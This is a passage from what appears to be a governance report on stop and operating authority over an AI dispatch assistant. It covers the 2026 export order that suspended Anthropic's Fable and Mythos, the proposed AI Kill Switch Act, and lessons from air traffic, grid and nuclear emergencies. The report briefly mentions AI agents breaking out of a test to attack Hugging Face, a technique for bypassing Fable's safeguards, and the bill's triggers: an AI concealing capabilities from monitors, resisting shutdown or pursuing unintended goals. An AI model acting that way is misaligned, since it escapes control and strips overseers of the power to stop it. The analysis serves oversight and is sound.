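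The order was an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

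Both grounds hold only if using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown points out that the department said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or source code. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

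Customers had no advance notice. GitHub (2026) announced on 12 June that it had suspended Fable throughout its Copilot coding assistant, where it had added the model three days earlier. It said that Claude Opus 4.8 and other Claude models still worked. Cosmic, a software company, automatically moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8. Its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* claims that there was no downtime.

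GitHub and Cosmic are providers in the sense used here. Their fallback was easy because an older model from the same developer remained available. Fable had also been on the market for only three days, so few services can have depended on it. Losing a model that had run ambulance dispatch for a year would be much harder, because B would have to choose between manual work and a substitute whose priorities no clinician had checked.

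Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Three days later, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask whether the department had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, what criteria it would use to restore access, and who would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

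On 26 June Lutnick allowed named partners to use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that restrictions on Fable remained. Mythos came back first although it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could approve its users by name.

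The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after about 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. This classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also refused harmless coding requests more often. DW reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

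The suspension probably did not prevent much harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, though the company ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reported that other departments had not reviewed the order and that Kessler thought they did not need to.

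The government claimed the right to stop the models, but Anthropic had the switch. The most useful detail for a joint body is that the switch could not separate users by nationality, so an order aimed at some users affected all of them.

### Four answers to who should decide

The case for letting the developer decide is convincing when the danger lies in the model itself, such as stolen or altered weights. A fault in the model may affect every application built on it, and only the developer can withdraw it from all of them at once. But a mistaken withdrawal also harms all of A's other customers, and the fault may lie in B's instructions or databases instead. The developer understands best how the model is built, but it doesn't understand the model's effects best, since A's new version passed A's tests while ambulances at C1 arrived late. Developers may also be reluctant to withdraw a product.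 Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

Deployers can argue that they are accountable for the service, see what happens to patients, and bear most of the consequences of both a fault and a shutdown. Because their m and h are closest to those of the public, their threshold should be closest to the right one. However, a deployer sees only its own patients, so C2, with one late arrival, would keep the assistant on. A stop at one service can also burden others, since C1's overflow goes to its neighbours. These objections support a duty to warn the neighbours, but they are poor reasons to make C1 keep using a system it believes is harming its patients.

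The case for a joint vote is that each member has only part of the evidence, the decision affects all of them, and people accept a decision more readily if they took part in it. But, as with a vote to convene the body, if only C1 has seen the fault, the other five may vote in good faith to continue. A vote also takes time and makes it harder to say afterwards who was responsible. It suits less urgent questions, such as whether to extend a stop to a service that has not asked for one.

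The argument for involving governments is that a fault can harm people who have no contract with any member, companies may gain from leaving a system on, and only the state can compel a company that refuses to act. The first two premises are often true. The third means that someone needs the power to compel companies, but not that officials will know when to use it. Governments also have their own interests. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the Fable order as further punishment of Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. That motive remains unproven.

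The members can choose different answers for different decisions. Each service should be able to stop the assistant in its own control room, and no vote should be able to prevent this. B should be able to stop it at a service that has evidence of harm, even if nobody there is available to agree. A general shutdown needs more care because it ends the overflow arrangements. B could order one alone if waiting would be dangerous, for example if an intruder had altered the assistant. Otherwise, B would need the services' agreement. The government could still compel a shutdown if an organisation that controls the system refused to stop it.

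### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the US Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give the government a specific power of this kind. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would cover AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could update the definitions of covered systems and companies.

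The companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider graduated measures: slowing the system, disabling one capability, suspending the system, and shutting it down.

An emergency order would require a finding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

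- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an order, compared with $2 million for other violations.

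The bill provides little protection for services that depend on the system. When making the rules, the Secretary must consider measures such as moving those services to a backup or an earlier version, and must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. However, the bill does not require an order to wait until an ambulance service, for example, has a working fallback, and users might hear of the order only after the system has stopped.

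A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Neither route would be open to the company's customers, so C1 could not appeal even if the order had disabled its dispatch assistant.

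The bill would not cover several of the incidents described here. The dispatch fault caused too few deaths, and the assistant was pursuing its intended goal, though badly. A method of bypassing Fable's safeguards is not a listed incident either, although the bill would leave the government's export powers in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could perhaps argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they had broken out, but it would have to do so during an emergency.

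In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He thinks misuse is more likely, and expects companies to settle for the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. An order can take effect within hours, as the Fable order did, but officials first have to learn of the incident, and the bill gives companies 15 days to report it. Thierer's doubt therefore seems justified for fast attacks, but less so for a dangerous system that a company refuses to turn off.

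On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take office on 3 January. Otherwise, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Narrow triggers and time limits

Emergency powers let someone act on weaker evidence than an ordinary decision requires. This is reasonable while waiting is dangerous and better evidence is not yet available. The conditions for using these powers should therefore be narrow, and the powers should expire.

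Narrow conditions for stopping a system let others check whether a stop was justified. In June 2026 nobody outside the government could check this, because the government had published no standard for how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards had to be to justify a stop. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow weaknesses as a general rule would halt nearly all new releases. The company supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute with a transparent process. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports a similar argument from the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it.

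A narrow list will leave out some dangers, as the bill leaves out the dispatch fault. This matters less if the list limits only orders against an unwilling organisation, because C1 can still turn off its own assistant for any reason and the joint body can still ask C3 to do the same.

Time limits force the person who gave the order to look at the evidence again. After a few hours, the clinician may have reviewed 20 calls, and the probability of a fault may have moved from 25 per cent to 5 or 90, but an order with no end date remains in force either way. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry for its orders and treats the Secretary's silence as a refusal to reconsider. If orders instead lapsed unless the Secretary justified them within five days, the burden would fall on the side that holds the power. This rule would need an exception for companies that withhold the evidence needed for the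 decision.

Older emergency laws offer some guidance on time limits. Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and much sooner if Parliament does not approve them. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but for more than four decades presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. A time limit therefore does little to restrain emergency powers if the official who holds them can extend them without new evidence.

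In the dispatch agreement, B might have the power to stop the assistant everywhere for up to 12 hours. Any extension would require new evidence and the services' agreement. When the 12 hours run out, B's power over the services should end, but the assistant should not restart automatically. Each service would then decide whether to keep it off in its own control room, and restarting it would require a separate decision.

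## Who is in charge during manual operation

Operating authority is the right to direct a service while people do the AI system's work by hand, including the right to delay or drop some of that work. In ambulance dispatch, whoever holds it decides which callers can wait, whether an ambulance may leave its own area, and which off-duty staff to call in. Developer A has a form of stop authority because it can withdraw the model, but it could not run an ambulance service. It employs no dispatchers, cannot see where the ambulances are and has no duty to the callers.

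A single decision stops the assistant, but someone must then run dispatch without it, making decisions every few minutes, perhaps all night. Whoever stops it should know who will take over that work. None of the AI incidents described so far forced an essential service into long manual operation, so the evidence on who should take charge comes from air traffic control, electricity and nuclear power.

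### The flight planning failure of 28 August 2023

NATS runs air traffic control over the UK. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, its system for processing airlines' flight plans failed. Although the system was conventional software rather than AI, the case resembles the dispatch example because several organisations were responsible for different parts of the response. NATS ran the service, Frequentis Comsoft had built the software, Eurocontrol managed the flow of traffic across Europe, and the airlines and airports had to look after the passengers.

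The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, appointed an independent panel to investigate. The panel's report, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), traces the failure to the plan for a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan contained the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. When the software searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, it matched the same code to Deauville in France, so the flight seemed to leave the UK before entering it. The software shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

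Staff then typed in flight plans at seven terminals. They could process about 60 an hour, compared with 800 in a typical busy hour. The controllers' computers held plans for the next four hours, but these became less accurate as flights changed their speed, route or height. Staff therefore spent most of their effort correcting the data for aircraft already in the air.

| Time | Repair | Traffic |
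|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems shut down | Manual entry begins |
| 09:06 | An on-call engineer starts to help from home | |
| 10:00 | | Supervisors meet to choose limits |
| 11:00 | | Limit of 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | The on-call engineer reaches the site | |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts its own specialist on the system | |
| 12:30 | | Limit of 60 an hour |
| 12:39 | Frequentis Comsoft joins | |
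| 13:00 | | Limit of 30 an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | |
| 15:24 | | NATS starts to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | | The last limit ends |

The operations supervisors, the most senior controllers on shift, chose the limits with the manager responsible for airspace capacity. NATS explained in its own investigation that they considered separate limits for many small areas but thought these would be too hard to apply and monitor. They instead set UK-wide limits based on how fast staff could enter data. The first limit could be well above 60 because the stored plans still covered many flights. NATS telephoned Eurocontrol at 10:43, and Eurocontrol issued the notice two minutes later. Eurocontrol held aircraft on the ground by giving them later take-off times. NATS staff also looked for individual flights they could safely exempt from the limits, and let 365 through.

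This part of the response worked well, and the panel learned of no safety incidents directly caused by the failure. The supervisors knew how much manual work the controllers could handle, but others at NATS knew less. Some thought the four hours of stored plans would delay any limits until almost the end of that period, while the supervisors expected the data to deteriorate sooner and applied limits after about two and a half hours. Controllers had also restricted traffic themselves in an earlier failure. The CAA's *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* reports that they followed agreed procedures, and that all departures from London's airports stopped at 14:55 and departures from European airports bound for the affected airspace stopped five minutes later.

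The repair went less well. NATS did not call its own specialist for more than three hours, or the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four. Nineteen minutes after joining, the supplier told staff how to isolate the flight plan, which a message queue had been repeatedly sending to the software. Automatic processing resumed 1 hour 48 minutes after NATS first called the supplier. If NATS had made that call an hour after the failure, and the remaining work had taken just as long, processing would have resumed at 11:20, before the two tighter limits. The work might well have taken longer, because NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes by the time they called.

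The panel said the repair was slow partly because the engineer spent an hour and a half travelling, staff followed the usual escalation steps, and the documents did not clearly show how the systems were connected. It also cited the lack of anyone accountable for managing the incident as a whole. NATS used joint decision-making, in which several managers share information and decide together. NATS's investigators thought that adding one person to oversee everything could have brought in the right experts sooner, but warned that in a complex incident one person may lose track of events.

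### What the airlines heard

Eurocontrol's notice reached airlines and airports 2 hours 13 minutes after the failure. Gatwick had heard from its control tower half an hour earlier, while some regional airports found out from BBC News. NATS held its first conference call with customers at 11:47, on a telephone system that could not handle the demand. Some of the information was unreliable. According to the panel's timeline, NATS told Gatwick at 11:40 that it had identified the fault, but it did not call the supplier that found the fault until an hour later.

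Airlines and airports had to make large decisions with little information. By 12:45 Heathrow had asked airlines to cancel their UK, Irish and European flights until 18:00. When NATS lifted the limits, much of the capacity went unused. At 20:30 controllers expected four arrivals an hour at Gatwick, where about 20 is normal. NATS had ended its conference calls at 15:00, but some passengers did not get home until the end of the week.

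The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, and the panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, but NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million. An organisation can therefore run the manual service safely and still give too little weight to the harm its decisions cause others. In the dispatch example, those affected include the neighbouring service C4 and the hospitals, so the person with operating authority should also have to warn them. Airlines told the panel they wanted a warning as soon as NATS suspected a problem. NATS feared that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented, but the panel recommended that it consider giving them earlier, with updates at fixed times.

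The panel made 34 recommendations. It asked NATS to review how to keep as much airspace open as possible during a failure, to match its engineering cover to the traffic, and to review how it communicates during disruption. It also wanted the whole sector to rehearse major incidents regularly, and NATS and its customers to set up a forum of senior leaders. None of the recommendations calls for a single incident manager, but Computer Weekly reported that NATS's investigators recommended reviewing other command structures, including one with a single incident manager, and giving guidance on when each is suitable.

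The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) reports that by December 2025 NATS had revised its command structure and created the post of Traffic Volume Manager, and that the sector had held its first joint exercise. The CAA still wanted more evidence about keeping airspace open and about the leaders' forum. It thought NATS's response to another incident, on 30 July 2025, had reduced the risk of a repeat of 2023. This is encouraging, though a single incident cannot show which changes helped.

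### Binding instructions on the power grid

Rules for the North American power grid set out in advance who may give orders to other companies. A reliability coordinator is an organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. Transmission operators run the lines within that area, and other companies run the power stations and local networks. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, has described the coordinators as "the entities with the highest level of authority" for reliable operation.

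The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's mandatory standards. Its *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017) requires these companies to obey the coordinator's operating instructions unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. The coordinator must also act, including by giving orders, when reliability requires it. NERC's table of violations classes as severe both a coordinator's failure to do so and a company's refusal without one of the permitted reasons.

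NERC explained in a filing that the coordinator is responsible for the limits that protect the interconnected grid, while each transmission operator is responsible for the limits on its own system. NERC cited the August 2003 blackout as proof that this division is essential in real time.

That blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two countries' joint task force found that alarm software had failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and that its operators did not realise how serious the situation had become. They could have shed load, which means cutting power to some customers to save the rest of the grid, and doing so early enough might have kept the failure local. NERC's standard on emergency operations, EOP-011, now requires transmission operators to plan for load shedding by hand, but such a plan still depends on someone in the control room noticing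 the emergency.

The ambulance services could agree to divide responsibility in a similar way, though without the federal penalties a power company can face for ignoring the coordinator.

### Emergency departures at nuclear plants

The grid standard covers orders between companies. US nuclear rules also address emergencies in which staff may have to break a rule to protect the public and have no time to ask permission. A plant's licence and technical specifications limit how staff may run the reactor. Section 50.54(x) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations lets staff depart from these documents in an emergency if two conditions are met. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent way to provide adequate or equivalent protection within the rules.

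Section 50.54(y) requires a licensed senior operator, or someone more senior, to approve the departure, according to NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. The plant must report the departure to the NRC within an hour but does not need the agency's consent first. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a parallel rule for plants licensed under the newer Part 53 also lets a "generally licensed reactor operator" approve a departure.

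With limited exceptions, the rules on an archived NRC page allow only licensed operators and senior operators to handle a reactor's controls. Without a licence, a senior manager cannot run the reactor, and neither can the engineer who designed it, even if she understands it better than anyone on shift.

A similar rule for the ambulance services would let a duty manager depart from routine procedure. Suppose ambulances normally may not cross a boundary without a call between the two control rooms, and the telephone line is busy. A C1 manager with a patient who cannot breathe could send the nearest C1 ambulance into C2's area and report it afterwards. Under the nuclear conditions, she could not do this merely because the queue was long.

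### Duty, trained staff and a live picture

These fields all give operating authority to people who must keep the service safe, are trained to do the work, and can see what is happening. A company with no duty to the callers might put its other customers first. A manager without trained staff can give orders that nobody can carry out. A manager without current information may cut too much work or too little.

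The list does not include technical knowledge of the failed system. Frequentis Comsoft, the supplier, knew better than NATS how the two systems worked together, but nobody proposed letting it decide how many aircraft could enter UK airspace. The panel thought the supplier bore some responsibility for the cause and that NATS was ultimately accountable for quality control and managing the risk. In the dispatch example, A and B should likewise have a lot of say over the repair but none over which patient gets the next ambulance.

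The three services meet the first two conditions, but nobody fully meets the third. B's logs cover all three services, but they stop updating once the control rooms switch to paper. Regional information therefore disappears just when the services need to share ambulances. The services would have to rebuild it, for instance by reporting every 15 minutes how many urgent calls are waiting and how many ambulances are free.

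A flying accident in Somerset in August 2021 shows what can happen when several organisations hold partial information and none takes charge. A pilot who was not qualified to fly in cloud became stuck above it. A unit that helps aircraft in distress passed him to the radar frequency of a nearby airport, where the cloud base was too low for the approach on offer. He lost control during the descent, and both people on board died. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch concluded in its *G-BXBU Safety Recommendation Document* that the air traffic units had obtained and exchanged too little information, were unsure of their roles, and had not made active decisions.

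### Four spare dispatchers for three services

Suppose that all three services are working by hand and that four spare dispatchers are available. C1 asks for three, C2 for two and C3 for one or two. Each request is reasonable from that service's point of view. The table gives invented estimates of how many urgent calls each extra dispatcher would save from waiting too long every hour:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
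|---|---|---|---|
| First extra dispatcher | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If C1 calls first and gets three of the four dispatchers, and C3 gets the last one, the dispatchers save 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 calls an hour and C2 gets nobody. Sending two to C1 and two to C2 saves 4 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 14. The three duty managers might agree on that split by negotiating, but C3 would have to accept getting nobody while its own callers waited.

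One person from one of the three services should therefore have the authority to share out spare staff among all of them. A lead from C1 may favour C1, perhaps without noticing. The services can reduce this risk by agreeing on a measure beforehand, such as the number of urgent calls waiting longer than a set limit, and recording the figures behind each decision. Their estimates will never be as neat as those in the table, but even a rough count would have shown that C2 needed help.

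### A lost link to the joint body

Suppose the lead, working from C1, has borrowed two of C2's ambulances, and then C2's connection fails. C2's manager does not know whether the lead still needs them. If she takes them back, the lead may count on ambulances that are no longer there. If C2's deputy lead assumes the lead has gone, two people may start giving orders to C3.

The members can prevent most of this confusion by agreeing that the lead's authority over a service expires after a set time without contact, such as 15 minutes. If the link fails at 02:10, C2's manager regains control of the borrowed ambulances at 02:25, once they have finished with their current patients, and the lead stops including them in the plan. Both can follow this rule without reaching each other, as long as their clocks agree.

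The deputy should take over only for services that have also lost contact with the lead. If C3 can still hear the lead, it keeps following the lead's orders and ignores the deputy's. C2 runs on its own until the link returns. This is safer than having C2 wait for instructions, though its patients may miss out on an available ambulance just across the boundary. The services should therefore have a second way to make contact, such as a radio channel that does not depend on H's machines or the office network.

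### A service that keeps the assistant on

C3, where the assistant has been working well, may refuse to switch to manual operation, and its manager may be right to refuse. C3 could also be more useful to the region with the assistant on, since it would have more capacity to take calls from C1.

Transferring these calls to C3 could also transfer the fault, because C1's notes contain the abbreviation that triggers it. The lead should be able to require C3's dispatchers to set priorities for transferred calls themselves, without the assistant's proposals. C3 could keep using the assistant for its own callers. This instruction falls under operating authority because it concerns shared work, whereas an order to turn the assistant off at C3 would fall under stop authority.

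The grid's grounds for refusal would be useful here. C3 could refuse the instruction if it had nobody qualified to set priorities by hand, but not merely because its manager trusted the assistant. She would have to give the reason at once so that the lead could send the calls elsewhere. If C3 refuses to stop using the assistant despite having evidence that it is harming C3's patients, the lead should not threaten to withhold ambulances to make it stop. B or the regulator would have to deal with the refusal under the rules for stopping the system, and C3's patients would still need help in the meantime.

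### A model order of authority

The three ambulance services could write the arrangement on one page. It assumes that a regional health authority funds them and can legally direct them in an emergency. The authority would attend the joint body as an observer until one of the takeover conditions below applied.

| Role | Holder and deputy | May decide | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty manager in each control room | The manager on shift; then the senior dispatcher | Which of the service's own calls can wait; emergency departures from routine procedure | Cannot direct another service's staff or ambulances |
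| Operations lead for the three areas | A senior dispatch manager on a weekly rota; the deputy works at another service | The order of changing to manual work; use of spare dispatchers; which less urgent calls all three services may delay | May move up to a quarter of a service's free ambulances, and more only with its consent; cannot restart the assistant |
| B's technical lead | The engineer on call; then a second engineer | How to find and repair the fault | No say in dispatch; needs the operations lead's consent to change any screen in use |
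| Duty director of the regional health authority | The director on call; then a named deputy | After a takeover, the sharing of staff and ambulances, requests for outside help, and which hospitals receive patients | Each control room still handles its own calls |

The operations lead should not also run a control room that night, because one job would soon leave too little time for the other. The order in which services switch to manual work applies to those that can safely wait. A service that believes the assistant is harming its patients may turn it off before its turn, but must tell the lead immediately. The figure of a quarter is a starting point that the services would need to test in an exercise. Without some limit, C2's manager would be responsible for patients she had no ambulances left to reach.

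The regional authority takes over when any of these conditions is met:

1. Urgent calls at two services have waited beyond the agreed limit for 20 minutes, even after the lead has shared out the spare staff.
2. All three services have been unable to reach either the lead or the deputy for 15 minutes.
3. A service has refused a binding instruction without a permitted reason.
4. The lead asks it to take over.

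The conditions are fixed because people tend to hope that the next repair will work. NATS activated its most senior incident team at 12:20, almost four hours after the failure, and by 12:30 Gatwick was asking airlines to cancel 80 per cent of their flights. NATS executives had been in contact since the morning, so they knew about the problem. With a set condition, everyone would at least have known when their role changed. The duty director should also get a message when the first control room switches to paper, so that they don't start without any information.

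A regional takeover also has drawbacks, because the director is further from the patients than the operations lead and may never have worked in dispatch. The director therefore takes over only decisions that cross the services' boundaries, much as a grid coordinator leaves local limits to local operators. The director also gains powers that the lead lacks, such as bringing in ambulances from another region. The former lead should stay on as an adviser, because she knows what she has promised and to whom.

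Every change of command needs a spoken handover. NATS describes a model in which one person stays accountable until formally passing the role to someone else, and the services could adopt the same rule. The outgoing lead would state where the borrowed ambulances are, which calls are waiting and which orders still apply. The incoming lead would repeat this and note the time. If nobody can reach the outgoing lead, the duty managers would supply the same information from their own records. The regional authority would return control to the lead once urgent calls had stayed within the agreed limit for an hour.

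## How long manual operation can last and who may end it

How long the ambulance services can manage without the assistant depends on how many calls arrive, how many the staff can handle by hand, and how long callers can safely wait. If the work needs 20 dispatchers and only 15 are available, some callers will have to wait, and an operations lead can only decide which ones.

### How fast the backlog grows

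Suppose 120 calls an hour arrive across the three areas. The 15 dispatchers on shift can handle 150 an hour with the assistant (ten each) but only 90 by hand (six each). While the assistant is off, the backlog grows by 30 calls an hour and reaches 120 calls after four hours. If the assistant then returns, the dispatchers can reduce the backlog by 30 calls an hour, so they need four more hours to clear it. If they could handle only 130 calls an hour with the assistant, clearing it would take 12 hours.

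Now suppose the services can tolerate a backlog of at most 60 calls. They reach it after 60 / 30 = 2 hours, so by then someone must have added staff or deferred work. The table shows how long various measures would keep the backlog within the limit:

| Measure | Growth of the backlog per hour | Time until 60 calls are waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2 hours |
| Four spare dispatchers from the start | 6 | 10 hours |
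| Four spare dispatchers after an hour | 30, then 6 | 6 hours |
| A shorter procedure that lets each dispatcher handle seven calls an hour | 15 | 4 hours |
| Deferring 30 less urgent calls an hour | 0 | Never |

With both the spare dispatchers and the shorter procedure, staff could handle 133 calls an hour, and the backlog would not grow. But if the spare dispatchers need 90 minutes to get to work, the lead has only half an hour after the switch to call them in. If they come from the next morning's shift, that shift could be short of staff. Deferred calls need a separate list, because the callers still need help and removing them from the queue makes the service look better than it is.

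If only 70 calls an hour arrive at four in the morning, manual staff can handle them all and clear 20 an hour from the backlog. A shutdown is therefore much easier at night, if it can safely wait a few hours.

### Setting a tolerance

UK financial regulators have a formal version of this limit, called the impact tolerance. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises conduct in the industry, introduced it in March 2022. A firm identifies its important business services, such as letting customers withdraw cash, and sets how much each can be disrupted before the harm becomes intolerable. The tolerance must include a length of time and may include other measures, such as the number of customers affected.

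Firms assume that the disruption has already happened, however unlikely it is. They map the people, technology and suppliers that the service needs, and test whether they could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Since the end of March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within it in those scenarios. Firms remain responsible when the service depends on an outside supplier, so they can't simply adopt the repair time in the supplier's contract as their tolerance.

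The joint body could set a tolerance in the same way. Its members would start with the service of getting ambulances to patients, not with the assistant. Clinicians would estimate how long callers of each priority can wait, and the members would turn those estimates into limits on the number of waiting calls, which a control room can count. A single limit of 60 calls would not be enough, because 55 of them might be waiting at C1. Each service therefore needs its own limit, and urgent calls need a separate, much lower one.

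The members would then compare the limits with the suppliers' promised repair times. If B promises to repair the assistant within four hours and the backlog reaches its limit in two, the services need to add staff or defer work for the other two hours. Developer A and host H can report their own repair times but should have no say in how long a patient can wait.

Passing the limit does not make the assistant safe to use. The UK regulators accept that a firm may have to leave a service off for longer than its tolerance because resuming would do more harm, for example by spreading a computer virus. Reaching the limit should prompt the ambulance services to add staff, defer more work or seek outside help. Any decision to restart should still depend on evidence about the fault.

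The members also need to decide how much work to drop. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* reports that CISA's CI Fortify initiative asks infrastructure operators to preserve a "minimum viable set of operations" during a cyber incident, even without internet, telephone, cloud or other outside services. For dispatch, the minimum could be answering every call, identifying the life-threatening ones and sending the nearest ambulance. Choosing the best hospital for each patient might have to wait.

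### Whether staff keep their skills

The figure of 90 calls an hour holds only if dispatchers can still do the work well by hand. After a year with the assistant, they may have lost some of the skill, and new recruits may never have learned it. Evidence on this comes mainly from medicine, particularly colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

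In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after, when doctors used AI for some patients but not others. The 19 experienced doctors in the study found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of about a fifth.

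The study was observational, so something other than AI might have caused the drop. The patients could have differed between the two periods. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period (about 1,380, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes the finding as a signal that needs further testing, not a demonstrated effect.

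A newer trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
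|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among the less experienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. After the clinics removed the AI, six of the 13 doctors did worse than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed about the same. Those figures could reflect ordinary variation or, for the less experienced doctors, another year or more of practice. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

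The trial also cannot rule out a sizeable loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a drop from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish drop, although the two teams counted different things.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore be temporary. This would only partly reassure the ambulance services, because an incident removes the assistant in the middle of normal use, and the average over a few hundred later colonoscopies is weak evidence of how staff would perform on the first night without it.

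AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and reported better results in later colonoscopies after training with AI. That sample is very small, and none of these studies measured dispatchers or how fast people work, so the services should measure their own manual capacity. If it has fallen from 90 calls an hour to 80, the backlog will reach 60 in an hour and a half instead of two hours.

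### Measuring it in practice

Many organisations do not even seem to know how quickly they could turn off their AI. ISACA (2026), an association of IT audit, security and governance professionals, polled more than 3,400 people around the world. Fifty-six per cent did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32 per cent thought it would take no more than an hour, and 7 per cent thought it would take longer. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12 per cent reported that their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI.

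The respondents answered as individuals, and those who did not know may have had colleagues who did. ISACA also sells courses and credentials in AI governance. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the software company Kiteworks found a similar gap when it surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals. In that survey, 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. None of these figures measures how long staff could do the work after a shutdown.

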